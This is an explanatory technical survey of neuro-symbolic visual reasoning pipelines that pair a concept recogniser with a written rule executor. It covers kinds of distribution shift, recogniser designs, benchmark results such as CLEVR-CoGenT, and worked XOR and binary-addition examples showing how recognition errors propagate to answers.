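# Neuro-symbolic pipelines that recognise concepts and then apply rules, and how robust they are to distribution shift

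## Two-stage pipelines and the kinds of distribution shift

Neuro-symbolic visual reasoning methods answer questions about images in two stages. First, a neural network called the concept recogniser turns the image into a list of human-readable properties, or concepts, such as "digit 3", "red" or "stop sign present". Then the rule executor, which can be a program, logic engine or circuit, derives the answer from that list by applying explicit rules. The usual alternative is an end-to-end model, a single neural network that maps the image and question directly to an answer. Much of the interest in the two-stage design comes from the hope that such a system will keep working when the test images differ from the training images.

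This section uses the notation of *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), in which x is the image, c its concepts and y the answer. The recogniser g maps images to concepts, and the rule f maps concepts to answers, so the system's output is f(g(x)). The image can influence the answer only through the concepts. An end-to-end model is a single function h, with output h(x). In Koh and colleagues' models f is a small network fitted to data, but in the pipelines discussed here f is a rule that somebody wrote down. This matters under distribution shift because a correct written rule still holds for unfamiliar concept values, where a fitted f can go wrong. When the image comes with a question, a program generator (a parser or a language model) translates the question into f, so f changes from one question to the next.

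The modern form of the design goes back to *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (visual question answering) by Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018). Their scene parser listed the objects in an image with their attributes, a second network turned the question into a program, and ordinary Python code ran the program on the list. The system answered 99.8% of questions correctly on CLEVR, a benchmark of computer-rendered scenes of simple solids with machine-generated questions. Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025), in *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, recount how a successor, the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, learned its concepts from questions and answers, without labelled images or programs. From 2023 on, large pretrained models replaced these components. Ke, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Explain Before You Answer*, trace five stages, from language models that reason over image descriptions to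 vision-language models (VLMs, which take images and text and produce text) that write out their own reasoning and act as agents. They define a reasoning step broadly, to include a sentence from a language model as well as a symbolic operation. Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, returned to a layout close to the 2018 one, with a VLM as recogniser and a logic circuit as executor. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) keeps one recogniser, trained with few labels, and changes the reasoner to suit the task.

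### One image, step by step

One of Chen and colleagues' tasks is small enough to work through by hand. An image shows three objects, each a square, triangle or circle, and each red, yellow or blue. The rule is that objects of the same shape have the same colour. Take an image with a blue square, a red triangle and a blue circle. The recogniser should output six concepts, a shape and a colour for each object. The executor then goes through the pairs of objects and checks, for each pair, whether the shapes differ or the colours match:

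y = AND over all pairs i < j of (shape i ≠ shape j OR colour i = colour j)

There are three pairs, the shapes differ in every one of them, and the answer is True.

Now suppose the recogniser mistakes the triangle for a square. The list then contains a blue square and a red square, that pair fails the check, and the answer is False instead of True. If the recogniser instead misreads the blue square as yellow, the list is still wrong but the answer is still True, because no other object on the list is a square. A recognition error therefore does not always make the answer wrong.

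An end-to-end model trained on such images receives pixels and the label True. It may learn the rule or only something correlated with it. "Three different shapes, therefore True" always holds in three-object images but is useless for images with five objects, where at least two must share a shape. The executor avoids this problem because it uses the same formula to check the ten pairs among five objects and the twenty-one among seven.

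### Why separation should help, and what it assumes

If the rule f is correct and only the images change, f(g(x)) can be wrong only where g(x) is wrong, so the probability of a wrong answer is at most the probability of a recognition error. Yi and colleagues give the analogy of a person who explores a scene by touch, with eyes closed, and can reason about it as easily as a person who sees it. The argument limits the source of errors to g but doesn't show that g is robust. The case for the pipeline therefore also depends on the claim that recognising concepts carries over to new images better than predicting answers does.

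There is some reason to believe that claim, because a concept such as wing colour occurs with many answers, so the training images show it in many contexts. Koh and colleagues tested this with photographs of 200 bird species. In training they pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, and at test time they shuffled the backgrounds. The standard end-to-end network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, while the models that predicted concepts first misclassified 48% to 50%. That is a real gain, but a system that gets about half the birds wrong is not robust in the everyday sense. Koh and colleagues call the experiment a toy, and they do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

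The argument also depends on the rule being correct for the new data as well as the old. A traffic rule that fits one country may be false in another. The rule's vocabulary must also cover what appears in the new images, and the concepts must mean what their names suggest. A recogniser trained only on final answers can attach the wrong meanings to its concepts and still answer every training question correctly, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut.

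*Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) describes three possible failures more formally. The recogniser may respond to noise or blur that doesn't change the content. The step from concepts to answer may not fit a new mix of concepts. The concept set may also be incomplete, in which case no mapping from concepts to answers could be consistent across old and new data. In experiments with large pretrained vision models and a fitted linear layer for the second step, concept-based prediction was not inherently more robust than prediction straight from the model's features, and it did worse when high-level content such as the background changed. A correct written rule removes the second failure but doesn't fix a fragile recogniser or a missing concept, so these results are a warning for pipelines with exact rules too.

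### Covariate shift

In statistics, a shift in which only the images change is called covariate shift. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) defines it as a shift where training and test inputs follow different distributions but the conditional distribution of outputs given inputs stays the same. In symbols, the data move from p(x) p(y | x) to q(x) p(y | x). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a cat and dog classifier that is trained on photographs and tested only on cartoons, where a cat should still be labelled a cat.

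Other shifts alter other factors. The thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists label shift, where the frequencies of the answers change but the look of each class does not, and concept shift, where p(y | x) changes. Concept shift means that the correct rule has changed, and the term is unrelated to concepts such as "red" or "digit 3". A pipeline has no protection against a change in the correct rule, although its owner can replace the old f with a new one.

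A subtler problem arises when test inputs lie entirely outside the range of the training data. For example, a training set of three-object images gives seven-object images probability zero. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the training distribution does not determine p(y | x) in such a region. No amount of training data can therefore establish that the rule stays the same there. That assumption has to come from outside the data, and in a pipeline it comes from the written rule f. Part of the pipeline's advantage is thus extra information, so comparing it with an end-to-end model that never received the rule would be unfair. Chen, Vergari and Zhao avoid this by including the rule, in words, in the prompt of their end-to-end models.

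If the answer y depends on the image x only through its concepts c, the joint distribution is p(c) p(x | c) p(y | c). Covariate shift changes p(c), p(x | c) or both, but leaves p(y | c) the same. When p(x | c) changes, the same concepts look different, and when p(c) changes, the mix of concepts changes. Choi and colleagues make much the same distinction between low-level and concept-level shifts.

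### Six kinds of change

A change in appearance is the simplest case of a change in p(x | c). Chen and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits so that every digit was red, or rotated each digit by ten degrees. Neither change alters a digit's identity, so any sum or logical formula over the digits keeps its value. *Super-CLEVR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) makes richer changes in appearance, using vehicles in place of CLEVR's solids. It varies the colours of doors and wheels and adds textures such as stripes, while keeping the scene layout and the questions fixed.

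A change in object count alters p(c). Researchers usually train on images with three objects and test on images with five or seven. Mao and colleagues argue that explicit reasoning over sets (finding "the orange things", then "the orange cylinders" among them) does not depend on how many objects a scene contains. This is true of f, but a larger count may create new difficulties for g, because more objects have to fit into one picture and the recogniser has to list them all.

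Concept frequency is how often each concept occurs. In Super-CLEVR's long-tailed variant, concepts are ranked by frequency and each is half as common as the one before it, so the most common of eight colours appears 128 times as often as the rarest. A model trained on such data has seen few examples of the rare colours. It may also have learned to favour the common ones when the image is unclear, and Li and colleagues test for this bias with images in which the order of frequencies is reversed.

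Combinations of concepts can change even when each concept is familiar from training. In one split of CLEVR, training cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow and training cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan; the test images swap the two sets of colours. Yi and colleagues' pipeline fell from 99.8% to 63.9% on the swapped images because its recogniser had learned to infer shape from colour; its rule executor made no mistakes. Four competing systems with neural reasoning, two of them plain end-to-end models, did worse than the pipeline on familiar combinations but better on the swapped images, where they scored between 68.7% and 78.8%.

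When the wording of a question changes but the image does not, the shift affects the program generator. The question "What color is the large bus behind the cyan car" contains two superfluous descriptions if the scene has only one bus, and Li and colleagues vary how much of this redundancy questions contain. Questions that people phrase freely are harder. On human-written questions about CLEVR images, Yi and colleagues' system reached at most 67.8% accuracy, even after further training on such questions.

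The vocabulary changes when test images contain objects or attributes that the system has no name for. In their three-shape task, Chen and colleagues gave test objects colours or shapes that never occur in training. A recogniser with a closed list of names cannot label these correctly. The same-shape rule can still work because it only compares objects with one another, so labelling every pentagon "square" does no harm unless the picture also contains a real square. A driving rule that mentions stop signs, by contrast, works only if the recogniser labels stop signs correctly.

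### Concept accuracy and task accuracy

Task accuracy is the share of images for which the final answer is correct. Concept accuracy, in the strict sense used by Chen and colleagues, is the share of images for which every concept is correct. If the rule is exact and correct, task accuracy is at least as high as strict concept accuracy. It can be higher because some concept errors leave the answer unchanged, as when the misread square left the answer at True.

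Koh and colleagues use a looser measure, the average accuracy across individual concepts, which is easy to confuse with the stricter one. On the birds with shuffled backgrounds, their recognisers got about 93% of individual attributes right. Each bird has 112 attributes, so that is roughly eight errors per bird, and the models classified the species correctly only about half the time.

Strict concept accuracy also falls as the number of objects grows, even if the recogniser is equally accurate on each concept. If it gets 99% of individual concepts right and its errors are independent, it will get all six concepts right in 94% of images with three coloured shapes, and all fourteen right in 87% of images with seven. Only accuracy below 87% would be evidence that concepts are harder to recognise in the seven-shape images.

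Robustness is often reported as the drop in accuracy between in-distribution test data, which resembles the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) test data, which does not. This drop alone can be very misleading. In Chen and colleagues' tests on the three-shape task, an untuned VLM fell about three points, from 65.05% on ordinary images to 61.85% on images with unseen shapes. After end-to-end fine-tuning, the same model fell twenty-seven points, from 99.97% to 72.88%. The untuned model looks far more robust by this measure, but it is less accurate on both sets of images. It also had little accuracy to lose, because the question has two possible answers and guessing gives around 50%.

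## Recognising concepts in an image

If a pipeline's rule is correct and its executor applies the rule exactly, any error must come from the concept recogniser. Researchers build recognisers in several ways, which differ in the labels they need and the errors they tend to make.

### A detector that fills in a table

Neural-Symbolic VQA (NS-VQA), the 2018 system by Yi and colleagues, recognises objects in two steps. First, the detection network Mask R-CNN proposes regions that may contain an object and gives each one an outline, a confidence score and a label. On CLEVR, the label is one of 48 combinations of shape, material and colour, such as "blue rubber cube". The system drops every region that scores below 0.9. A second network then takes the cut-out object and the full image as input and estimates the object's position and pose. The result is a table with one row per object and columns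 for shape, size, colour, material and coordinates, which uses less than 100 bytes per image.

This design needs complete labels. CLEVR doesn't include object outlines, so Yi and colleagues rendered 4,000 images of their own and recorded the outline and every attribute of every object. Labelling photographs this fully would take much more work, because a rendering program already has this information.

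An object that scores 0.89 falls below the threshold and is left out of the table, so any count that should include it comes out one too low. A lower threshold would add more objects that aren't in the image. An unfamiliar object is either left out or given one of the 48 labels. When Yi and colleagues retrained the system on scenes from the game Minecraft, most of its wrong answers came from objects that were largely hidden behind others.

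### When colour gives away the shape

NS-VQA's performance collapsed on CLEVR-CoGenT because it misidentified object attributes. In this benchmark, cubes and cylinders have separate sets of colours in split A, which is used for training, and swap them in split B, while spheres can have any colour in both. Colour alone therefore distinguishes cubes from cylinders in split A, and nothing in the training objective favours edges and curves over colour. If the detector kept its 48 combined labels, sixteen of them (such as "red rubber cube") had no training examples. A network that relies on colour records a red cube from split B as a cylinder in the table, and the executor then reasons correctly from a wrong description of the scene.

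Yi and colleagues tried several remedies, all of them in the recogniser. The question parser saw only split A throughout.

| How the recogniser was trained | Task accuracy on split A | Task accuracy on split B |
|---|---|---|
| Split A only | 99.8% | 63.9% |
| Split A, then 1,000 images from split B | 64.9% | 98.9% |
| Split A, then images from both splits | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Split A only, with shape read from grey images | 99.6% | 98.4% |
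| Ordinary CLEVR images, with all colour combinations | 99.8% | 99.7% |

After further training on split B alone, the network still relied on colour but with the association reversed, and its accuracy on split A fell to about what its accuracy on split B had been. Training on both splits worked because colour no longer predicted shape.

Using grey images is the most interesting remedy because it needed no data from split B. A separate network classified shape from a version of the image without colour, so it had to use form. This raised accuracy on split B from 63.9% to 98.4% and lowered it by 0.2 points on split A. The method worked because the researchers knew which property was misleading and could remove it without destroying the evidence for shape. In photographs, the misleading property may be a background or camera setting that nobody has thought of, and it may be impossible to filter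 out.

Because the design separates recognising concepts from applying rules, the repair needed annotated images but no new questions or programs. The competing systems were trained further on 3,000 images and 30,000 questions from split B. FiLM, one of the strongest, then scored 96.9% on split B but only 81.1% on split A.

### Concepts as learned vectors

Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, removed the need for attribute labels. Their system also starts with a detector, but it describes each object by a list of numbers instead of a row of names. For each attribute, a small network (an "operator") maps that list into a separate space. Every concept is a vector in one of these spaces, and the system compares the object with the concept by the cosine of the angle between them:

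P(object is a cube) = sigmoid((cos(ShapeOf(object), v_cube) − γ) / τ)

Here v_cube is the learned vector for "cube", and the constants γ and τ shift and scale the result. The program runs on these probabilities, so training can propagate an error in the final answer back to the vectors and correct them. Training used 5,000 images with 20 questions each. The detector also needed 4,000 images with boxes drawn around the objects, so the system did not learn from questions and answers alone.

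The learned concepts were about 99% accurate for every object property on ordinary CLEVR images. Spatial relations such as "left of" came out worse, because no CLEVR question asks about them directly. The recogniser also coped with larger scenes. After training on scenes with fewer than six objects, the system scored 98.9% on scenes of that size and 98.7% on scenes of any size, where a strong neural competitor called TbD fell from 98.8% to 94.3%. (The test left out questions that count more than six objects.)

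Representing concepts as vectors makes it fairly easy to add new ones. Mao and colleagues trained the system without any purple objects. It still needed images of purple objects to learn the concept, but after being given 100 of them, it correctly answered 93.9% of questions about such scenes.

Although it represents concepts as vectors, the system also learned to judge shape by colour when trained directly on CoGenT's split A. It reached 98.8% on split A and 98.9% on split B only when Mao and colleagues trained the attribute operators beforehand and froze them, so that training on split A could change the concept vectors but not the features behind them. The separation of colour from shape came from that earlier training, which, as with the grey images, supplied information that split A doesn't contain.

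### Concept bottlenecks

The models in Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, called concept bottleneck models, have a simpler design. Each is an ordinary image network with one layer in which every unit stands for a named concept, such as a black wing. Training pushes each unit's output towards the label for its concept, and the model computes its answer from that layer alone. Standard training requires a label for every concept on every training image.

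The concept layer describes the image as a whole. This works for a photograph of a single bird, but in a scene with several objects, a rule can't determine whether there is a red cube just from the presence of "red" and "cube". *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models* (Giannini, 2024) extends the design to relations between objects.

Choosing the concepts in advance is also risky. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out that such concepts may carry too little information about the answer, or may be impossible to learn from the available images. They note that models built on these concepts often do much worse than ordinary networks once researchers control for information leakage. Leakage means that a unit's exact score, say 0.62 rather than 0.58, carries information about the answer that has nothing to do with the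 concept. A fitted second step can exploit this information, but a written rule that receives only "yes" or "no" mostly can't. A poor choice of concepts should therefore hurt a rule-based pipeline at least as much as one with a fitted second step.

Because labels are costly, many researchers let large pretrained models supply them. The survey *What's in the Bottle?* counts more than 100 papers on concept bottlenecks by 2025 and credits language models and VLMs with making concept extraction feasible at scale. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole et al., 2025) tests how good concepts are when VLMs supply the labels instead of experts. On some tasks the VLM's labels differed considerably from the experts', and concept accuracy did not reliably predict other measures of concept quality. This matters because a written rule depends on a concept such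 as "black wing" meaning what the rule's author intended.

### A VLM as recogniser

A VLM can also recognise the concepts itself. The prompt lists the concepts and their allowed values, shows a few example images with the correct values, and ends with the new image. The VLM replies in text, and a short program turns the reply into symbols for the rule. This method needs labels only for the examples in the prompt, although Chen, Vergari and Zhao also fine-tuned their VLM on concept labels. *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* describes a variant in which the VLM writes descriptions of the visual concepts and a small additional model extracts the concepts from the text.

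This recogniser can miss objects and misread attributes like any other, but the text interface adds new ways to fail. The reply may break off or come in a format the program can't read. It may also use a different word from the rule, such as "crimson" for "red" or "box" for "cube". A table of synonyms fixes the easy cases, but somebody has to decide whether to map a word like "maroon" to red or brown.

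Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) met a version of this problem in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* when testing whether VLMs recognise particular plants, animals, landmarks and celebrities. Replies to open questions such as "What is the plant in the image?" were hard to grade, so they asked yes-or-no questions instead. Because VLMs tend to say yes, a model passed only if it accepted the right name and rejected three wrong names of the same kind. Random yes-or-no guesses would pass one test in sixteen on average. A pipeline could use the same method to keep replies inside its vocabulary, but it would need many more calls to the VLM.

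### Recognisers trained with few labels

Between full labelling and none lies a compromise in which the network sees many images but learns the names from a small share of them. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* uses a network with a fixed number of "slots" that compete for parts of the image, so that each slot should end up holding one object. The network learns from unlabelled images by reconstructing them from its slots. On the labelled images, it also learns to keep shape, colour and so on in separate parts of each slot. Accuracy on CLEVR depended heavily on the concept:

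| Share of 70,000 images with labels | Size | Material | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88.1% | 83.6% | 71.4% | 21.8% |
| 15% | 97.4% | 94.1% | 84.1% | 78.7% |
| 100% | 98.8% | 96.8% | 93.1% | 91.4% |

CLEVR has eight colours and two sizes, so random guessing would give 12.5% accuracy for colour and 50% for size. With 700 labelled images, the network had barely begun to learn colour.

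Even with 15% of images labelled, and assuming independent errors, the network gets all four attributes right for only about 61% of objects, and for all five objects in a five-object scene about 8% of the time. Labelling every image raises the whole-scene figure to only about 36%, not counting missed objects. These error rates are tolerable for a rule that checks for one large red sphere, but not for a rule about all objects in the scene.

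The same researchers tested the recogniser on changed images, and it mostly failed without further training. A network trained on plain CLEVR and then fine-tuned on CLEVR-Tex, a version with heavily textured surfaces, reached 91% on shape and 98.5% on size but 22% on colour. A network transferred the other way, from textured to plain, reached about 90% on all concepts. Varied surfaces in the training data seem to matter a lot for recognising colour.

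With 1% of the labels on a set of skin-lesion photographs, the slot network classified lesions from a different collection as malignant or benign with 74.7% accuracy, compared with 69.5% for DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model. This result is probably weaker than it looks. With 15% or more of the labels, DINOv2 was ahead every time. The slot network was also more accurate on the new collection than on the one it had trained on (65.7%), and its accuracy on the new collection fell when it was given more labels. This pattern could arise if the network called most lesions benign and a high proportion of the new collection was benign. In the original collection, the concepts it learned from 1% of the labels were nearly useless for finding malignant lesions. A decision tree built on them reached an F1 score of 0.16, where 1 is perfect.

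A follow-up by the same group, *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning* (Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel, 2026), gives stronger evidence. Its training method penalises correlation between the parts of a slot that hold different concepts, and shifts capacity from concepts the network has learned well to those that lag behind. With DINOv2 image features and 5% of CLEVR images labelled, the network reached 95% or more on size, shape and material and 75.4% on colour. With 15% labelled, colour rose to 84.6%.

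They then tested it on CLEVR-Hans3, where the training images contain deliberate false clues, such as a shape that always comes in one colour, but the test images don't. A rule learner worked out the classes from the recognised concepts.

| System on CLEVR-Hans3 | Share of images with concept labels | With false clues | Without false clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end network | none | 100.0% | 70.3% |
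| Slots on DINOv2 features, then rules | 1% | 72.8% | 71.2% |
| Slots on DINOv2 features, then rules | 5% | 98.2% | 97.0% |
| Slots on features learned from scratch, then rules | 15% | 73.9% | 72.5% |
| Slots on features learned from scratch, then rules | 75% | 98.3% | 97.3% |

The pipelines lose little accuracy when the clues disappear, but two of them start from a much lower accuracy. With 15% of labels and no pretrained features, the pipeline was only about two points better than the end-to-end network on images without the clues. With 1% of labels, the DINOv2 version's results had a standard deviation of 18 points between runs. The pipeline needed either good pretrained features or many labels to clearly outperform the end-to-end network, which had neither in this comparison. On the harder CLEVR-Hans7, the DINOv2 version with 5% of labels scored 87.6% on the test images, compared with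 51.4% for the end-to-end network.

Tiwari and colleagues name two remaining weaknesses. The maximum number of objects must be set before training, so the slots can't hold every object in a scene that exceeds it. The compression also discards fine detail that may matter in textured images.

### How much of a VLM's error is perception?

In a pipeline that uses a VLM as recogniser, an exact rule can replace the VLM's reasoning but not its perception. How much the rule helps therefore depends on how many of the VLM's mistakes come from faulty reasoning and how many from misperceiving the image.

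In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took questions that a VLM had answered wrongly and measured how many errors they could repair by improving its perception or its reasoning, one at a time. To improve perception, they had a stronger model describe the image in detail without seeing the question, and the weaker VLM answered again with the help of that description. To improve reasoning, they had the weaker VLM write the description and the stronger model answer from it. The stronger models were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-Luna. The share of errors that each intervention repaired is the VLM's "headroom" in that ability.

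The study tested four open-weight VLMs (two small Qwen3-VL models, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 27B) on 200 questions from each of 17 benchmarks. On average, better perception fixed 43% to 48% of a model's errors, and better reasoning fixed 33% to 43%. Many errors could be fixed either way, so the two shares overlap. The shares varied widely by benchmark. On PerceptionBench, a test of fine visual detail, better perception fixed 35% to 43% of errors and better reasoning fixed 13% to 20%. On the university-level questions of MMMU, better reasoning fixed more errors than better perception for all four models.

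The method depends on descriptions preserving what a VLM has seen. Yang and colleagues checked this by having each VLM answer from its own description alone, and average accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 3.4 points. A more serious worry is that the comparison somewhat favours perception. A perception repair counted if it worked with either stronger model's description, with or without the image, giving it up to four attempts. A reasoning repair had two, and the stronger model also had to answer correctly from the original image. The extra attempts may explain part of perception's lead, especially on multiple-choice questions, where a second guess can succeed by luck.

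Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing to Thinking*, report a far higher share for perception. They had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read Qwen3-VL-8B's written reasoning on three sets of visual mathematics problems, and it found a perception error in 86.9% of the wrong answers. Human checkers agreed with 33 of 40 of its judgements. But reasoning that misreads a detail may also contain other errors. On MathVista, a benchmark used in both studies, Yang and colleagues could repair only 15% to 24% of errors with better descriptions, and even fewer with better reasoning. The two studies tested different models and also meant different things by "perception error", and the 86.9% is not the share of wrong answers that good perception would correct.

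Training can reduce these errors, though so far not by much. Wu and colleagues built a set of questions that VLMs got wrong from the image but right from a written caption, so the errors had to come from perception. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on these questions first, then on reasoning in text, then on visual reasoning. Answers with perception errors fell from 857 to 781 out of 3,044, compared with 805 when they mixed all the training data together. Average accuracy on visual mathematics rose from 45.2% to 51.1%, compared with 49.6% for the mixture. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the image-processing part of the network could change only during staged training.

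Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, seems to help reasoning more than perception. Yang and colleagues found that its gains were smaller when models had more room to improve their perception. In the smallest model they trained, it raised the average score over seven benchmarks from 44.0% to 46.5%, but the PerceptionBench score fell from 22.7% to 21.3%. A VLM can therefore score better on benchmarks without being better at recognising concepts.

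### What a pipeline inherits

The reasoning intervention closely resembles a two-stage pipeline, in which one model describes the image and a better reasoner works from the description. If the comparison holds, replacing a VLM's reasoning with a perfect reasoner would fix roughly a third to two-fifths of its errors on these benchmarks. This estimate is rough because a neuro-symbolic pipeline reasons from a list of concepts. Such a list contains much less information than a page of description, which would lower the share of errors fixed, but it may also be easier to get right. None of these studies compares familiar images with shifted ones, so they don't show how this share changes under shift.

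A pipeline should avoid some errors because it always passes the name of the recognised concept explicitly to the next step. Vo and colleagues found cases where a VLM recognised the person or animal in a picture but answered a factual question about it correctly only when the question included the name. When they predicted the type of failure in advance and applied the matching remedy (a repaired image, help with the name, a reworded question or a supplied fact), accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points. For recognition failures, a pipeline can use only the remedies that change the image or text given to the recogniser.

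One such remedy is to tell the VLM where to look. *Perceive-to-Reason* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on V-Star, a benchmark of questions about small details in large photographs. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 81.7% unaided and 90.6% when the researchers supplied the correct regions as boxes and enlarged crops. When the model first chose the regions itself and then answered from the crops, it scored 89.0% without further training. Most of the gain therefore came from splitting the task into two steps, much as NS-VQA's detector cuts out each object before a second network examines it.

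## Applying the rules and carrying recognition errors to the answer

Researchers write the executor's rules as ordinary programs, logic programs or circuits. For a definite list of concepts, all three give the same answer if they encode the same rule. They differ mainly in how well they handle a recogniser's uncertainty.

### Programs, logic programs and circuits

To count the red cubes in a scene, NS-VQA's Python program keeps the rows of the object table whose colour is red, then keeps those whose shape is cube, and counts the remaining rows. If the table lists a red cube, a red sphere and a blue cube, two rows pass the first step, one passes the second, and the answer is 1.

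A logic program states the conditions under which something is true, and an interpreter searches for a way to derive it. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, write the addition of two handwritten digits as a single rule:

addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, N1), digit(Y, N2), Z is N1 + N2

X and Y are images and Z is a number. The sign ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and", so Z is the sum of the digits in the two images if X shows N1, Y shows N2 and Z equals N1 + N2. A neural network supplies the "digit" facts. The interpreter works backwards from the query, so to check whether the digits in two images add up to 1, it considers only 0 and 1, because a larger digit would make the sum too big.

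A circuit is a graph of AND, OR and NOT gates with true-or-false inputs. Knowledge compilation translates a logical formula into a circuit that makes later calculations easy. *SDD* (Darwiche, 2011) introduced a common target for this translation, the sentential decision diagram (SDD). A compiler can join two SDDs with any logical operator in polynomial time, so it can build small circuits for parts of a rule and then combine them. The result may still be very large. For a formula with n variables in the standard clause form, Darwiche's bound on the size grows in proportion to n × 2^w, where w is the formula's treewidth, a measure of how interconnected its variables are. Treewidth stays small when the variables form a chain and approaches n when every variable interacts with every other.

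### Three rules

Chen and colleagues built their main tests around three rules. The first is addition. The image shows two rows of handwritten digits, each row is a number, and the answer is their sum. The rule works on binary digits (bits). Let a_i and b_i be the bits of the two numbers at position i, counted from the right, and let c_i be the carry into that position, with c_0 = 0. Then:

x_i = a_i XOR b_i

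s_i = x_i XOR c_i

c_(i+1) = (a_i AND b_i) OR (x_i AND c_i)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The bits s_i, with the last carry in front, are the sum. This is ordinary column addition in base two.

The second rule is the XOR, or parity, of a row of handwritten 0s and 1s. The answer is 1 if the row contains an odd number of 1s. The circuit combines the first two digits, then combines the result with each remaining digit in turn.

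The third is the check that objects of the same shape have the same colour. Its circuit takes comparisons as inputs, such as "objects 1 and 2 differ in shape" and "objects 1 and 2 match in colour", which ordinary code computes from the recognised names. Three objects give six such inputs and seven give 42.

### From 640 and 280 to 920

In Chen and colleagues' worked example for addition, the VLM looks at an image and replies "Answer: 640, 280". A parser takes the two numbers out of the text and writes each one with ten bits, which is enough for any three-digit number:

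640 = 1010000000 (512 + 128)

280 = 0100011000 (256 + 16 + 8)

The circuit applies the three formulas at each position. No position has a 1 in both numbers, so no carry arises and each sum bit is x_i. The output is 1110011000, or 512 + 256 + 128 + 16 + 8, which is 920.

Adding 809 and 489, the numbers in another of their images, does require carries. Both numbers are odd, so a_0 and b_0 are both 1, which makes s_0 = 0 and c_1 = 1. At the next position both numbers have a 0, so the carry becomes the sum bit. The result is 10100010010, or 1298, and its leftmost bit is the carry out of the tenth position.

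The circuit adds whatever numbers it receives. If the VLM reads 640 as 540, four of the ten input bits change and the circuit returns 820. Because one misread digit can change several bits, it makes sense to count errors in decimal digits. If the VLM drops a digit and writes "64, 280", the circuit returns 344 without warning.

### When a circuit is worth compiling

A line of Python can also add 640 and 280, with no compilation. So far the recogniser has output hard symbols, meaning one definite value per concept, so a program and a circuit are two ways of writing the same function. When Chen and colleagues replaced their XOR circuit with a short Python program, task accuracy was almost identical. The pipeline is robust in these tests because the rule is correct, and how the rule is encoded matters little.

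Running the rule takes almost no time, whether it is written in Python or compiled into a circuit. On 3,000 images of three-digit addition, the pipeline with the circuit took 201.5 seconds, and the same VLM answering directly took 207.7. Python is more convenient when input size varies, because a circuit has a fixed number of inputs. Three-digit numbers need ten bits and seven-digit numbers need 24, so switching between them requires a new circuit. Much of this work is automatic, though. Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) keep the rules in separate files in their code release, *VLC*, and a single program parses and compiles them.

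Compilation is useful when the recogniser passes on probabilities and the executor has to consider many possible readings of an image. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) explains that most of the computation happens once, offline, and each later query needs little.

### How misread symbols change the answer

Suppose the executor receives hard symbols and the recogniser misreads each symbol independently with probability e. How often the answer is right depends on the rule.

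For XOR, every misread bit flips the answer, and a second misreading flips it back. The answer is therefore right when the number of misread bits is even. To find the probability of this, write +1 for a bit read correctly and −1 for a misread one. The product of these numbers over all m bits is +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Each number averages (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e, and for independent errors the average of a product is the product of the averages, (1 − 2e)^m. This average is also the probability of a right answer minus the probability of a wrong one. Since those two probabilities add up to 1:

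P(XOR right) = (1 + (1 − 2e)^m) / 2

With e = 0.05, this gives about 86% for three bits and 74% for seven. For very long rows it approaches 50%, which is chance level.

For addition, a single misread digit always changes the sum. The answer is certainly right if all 2m digits are right, so:

P(sum right) ≥ (1 − e)^(2m)

With e = 0.05, that is about 74% for two three-digit numbers and 49% for two seven-digit numbers. The true figure is slightly higher because errors can cancel, as when 640 is read as 650 and 280 as 270. If all wrong digits are equally likely, cancellation adds less than 0.1 percentage points even for seven-digit numbers.

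Chen and colleagues' results can be used to check the XOR formula. The predicted figures in the table below are based on the per-digit error rate that, if errors were independent, would produce the measured share of images with every digit right. The fine-tuned recogniser was trained on concept labels for three-digit images only.

| Recogniser | Digits | Every digit right | XOR right, predicted | XOR right, measured |
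|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 3 | 97.1% | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| Untuned | 5 | 64.5% | 69.9% | 72.8% |
| Untuned | 7 | 48.8% | 60.9% | 60.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 5 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 90.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 7 | 74.9% | 77.7% | 83.8% |

The prediction is within three points except in the last row, where it is six points too low. That would happen if errors tended to come in pairs, for example when the VLM swaps a neighbouring 0 and 1.

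The formula can't predict e itself on new images, which is its bigger limitation under shift. The untuned recogniser's implied error rate per digit was about 1% on three-digit images and almost 10% on seven-digit images. With e measured on the three-digit images, the formula predicts 94% accuracy on the seven-digit ones, but the pipeline scored 60%.

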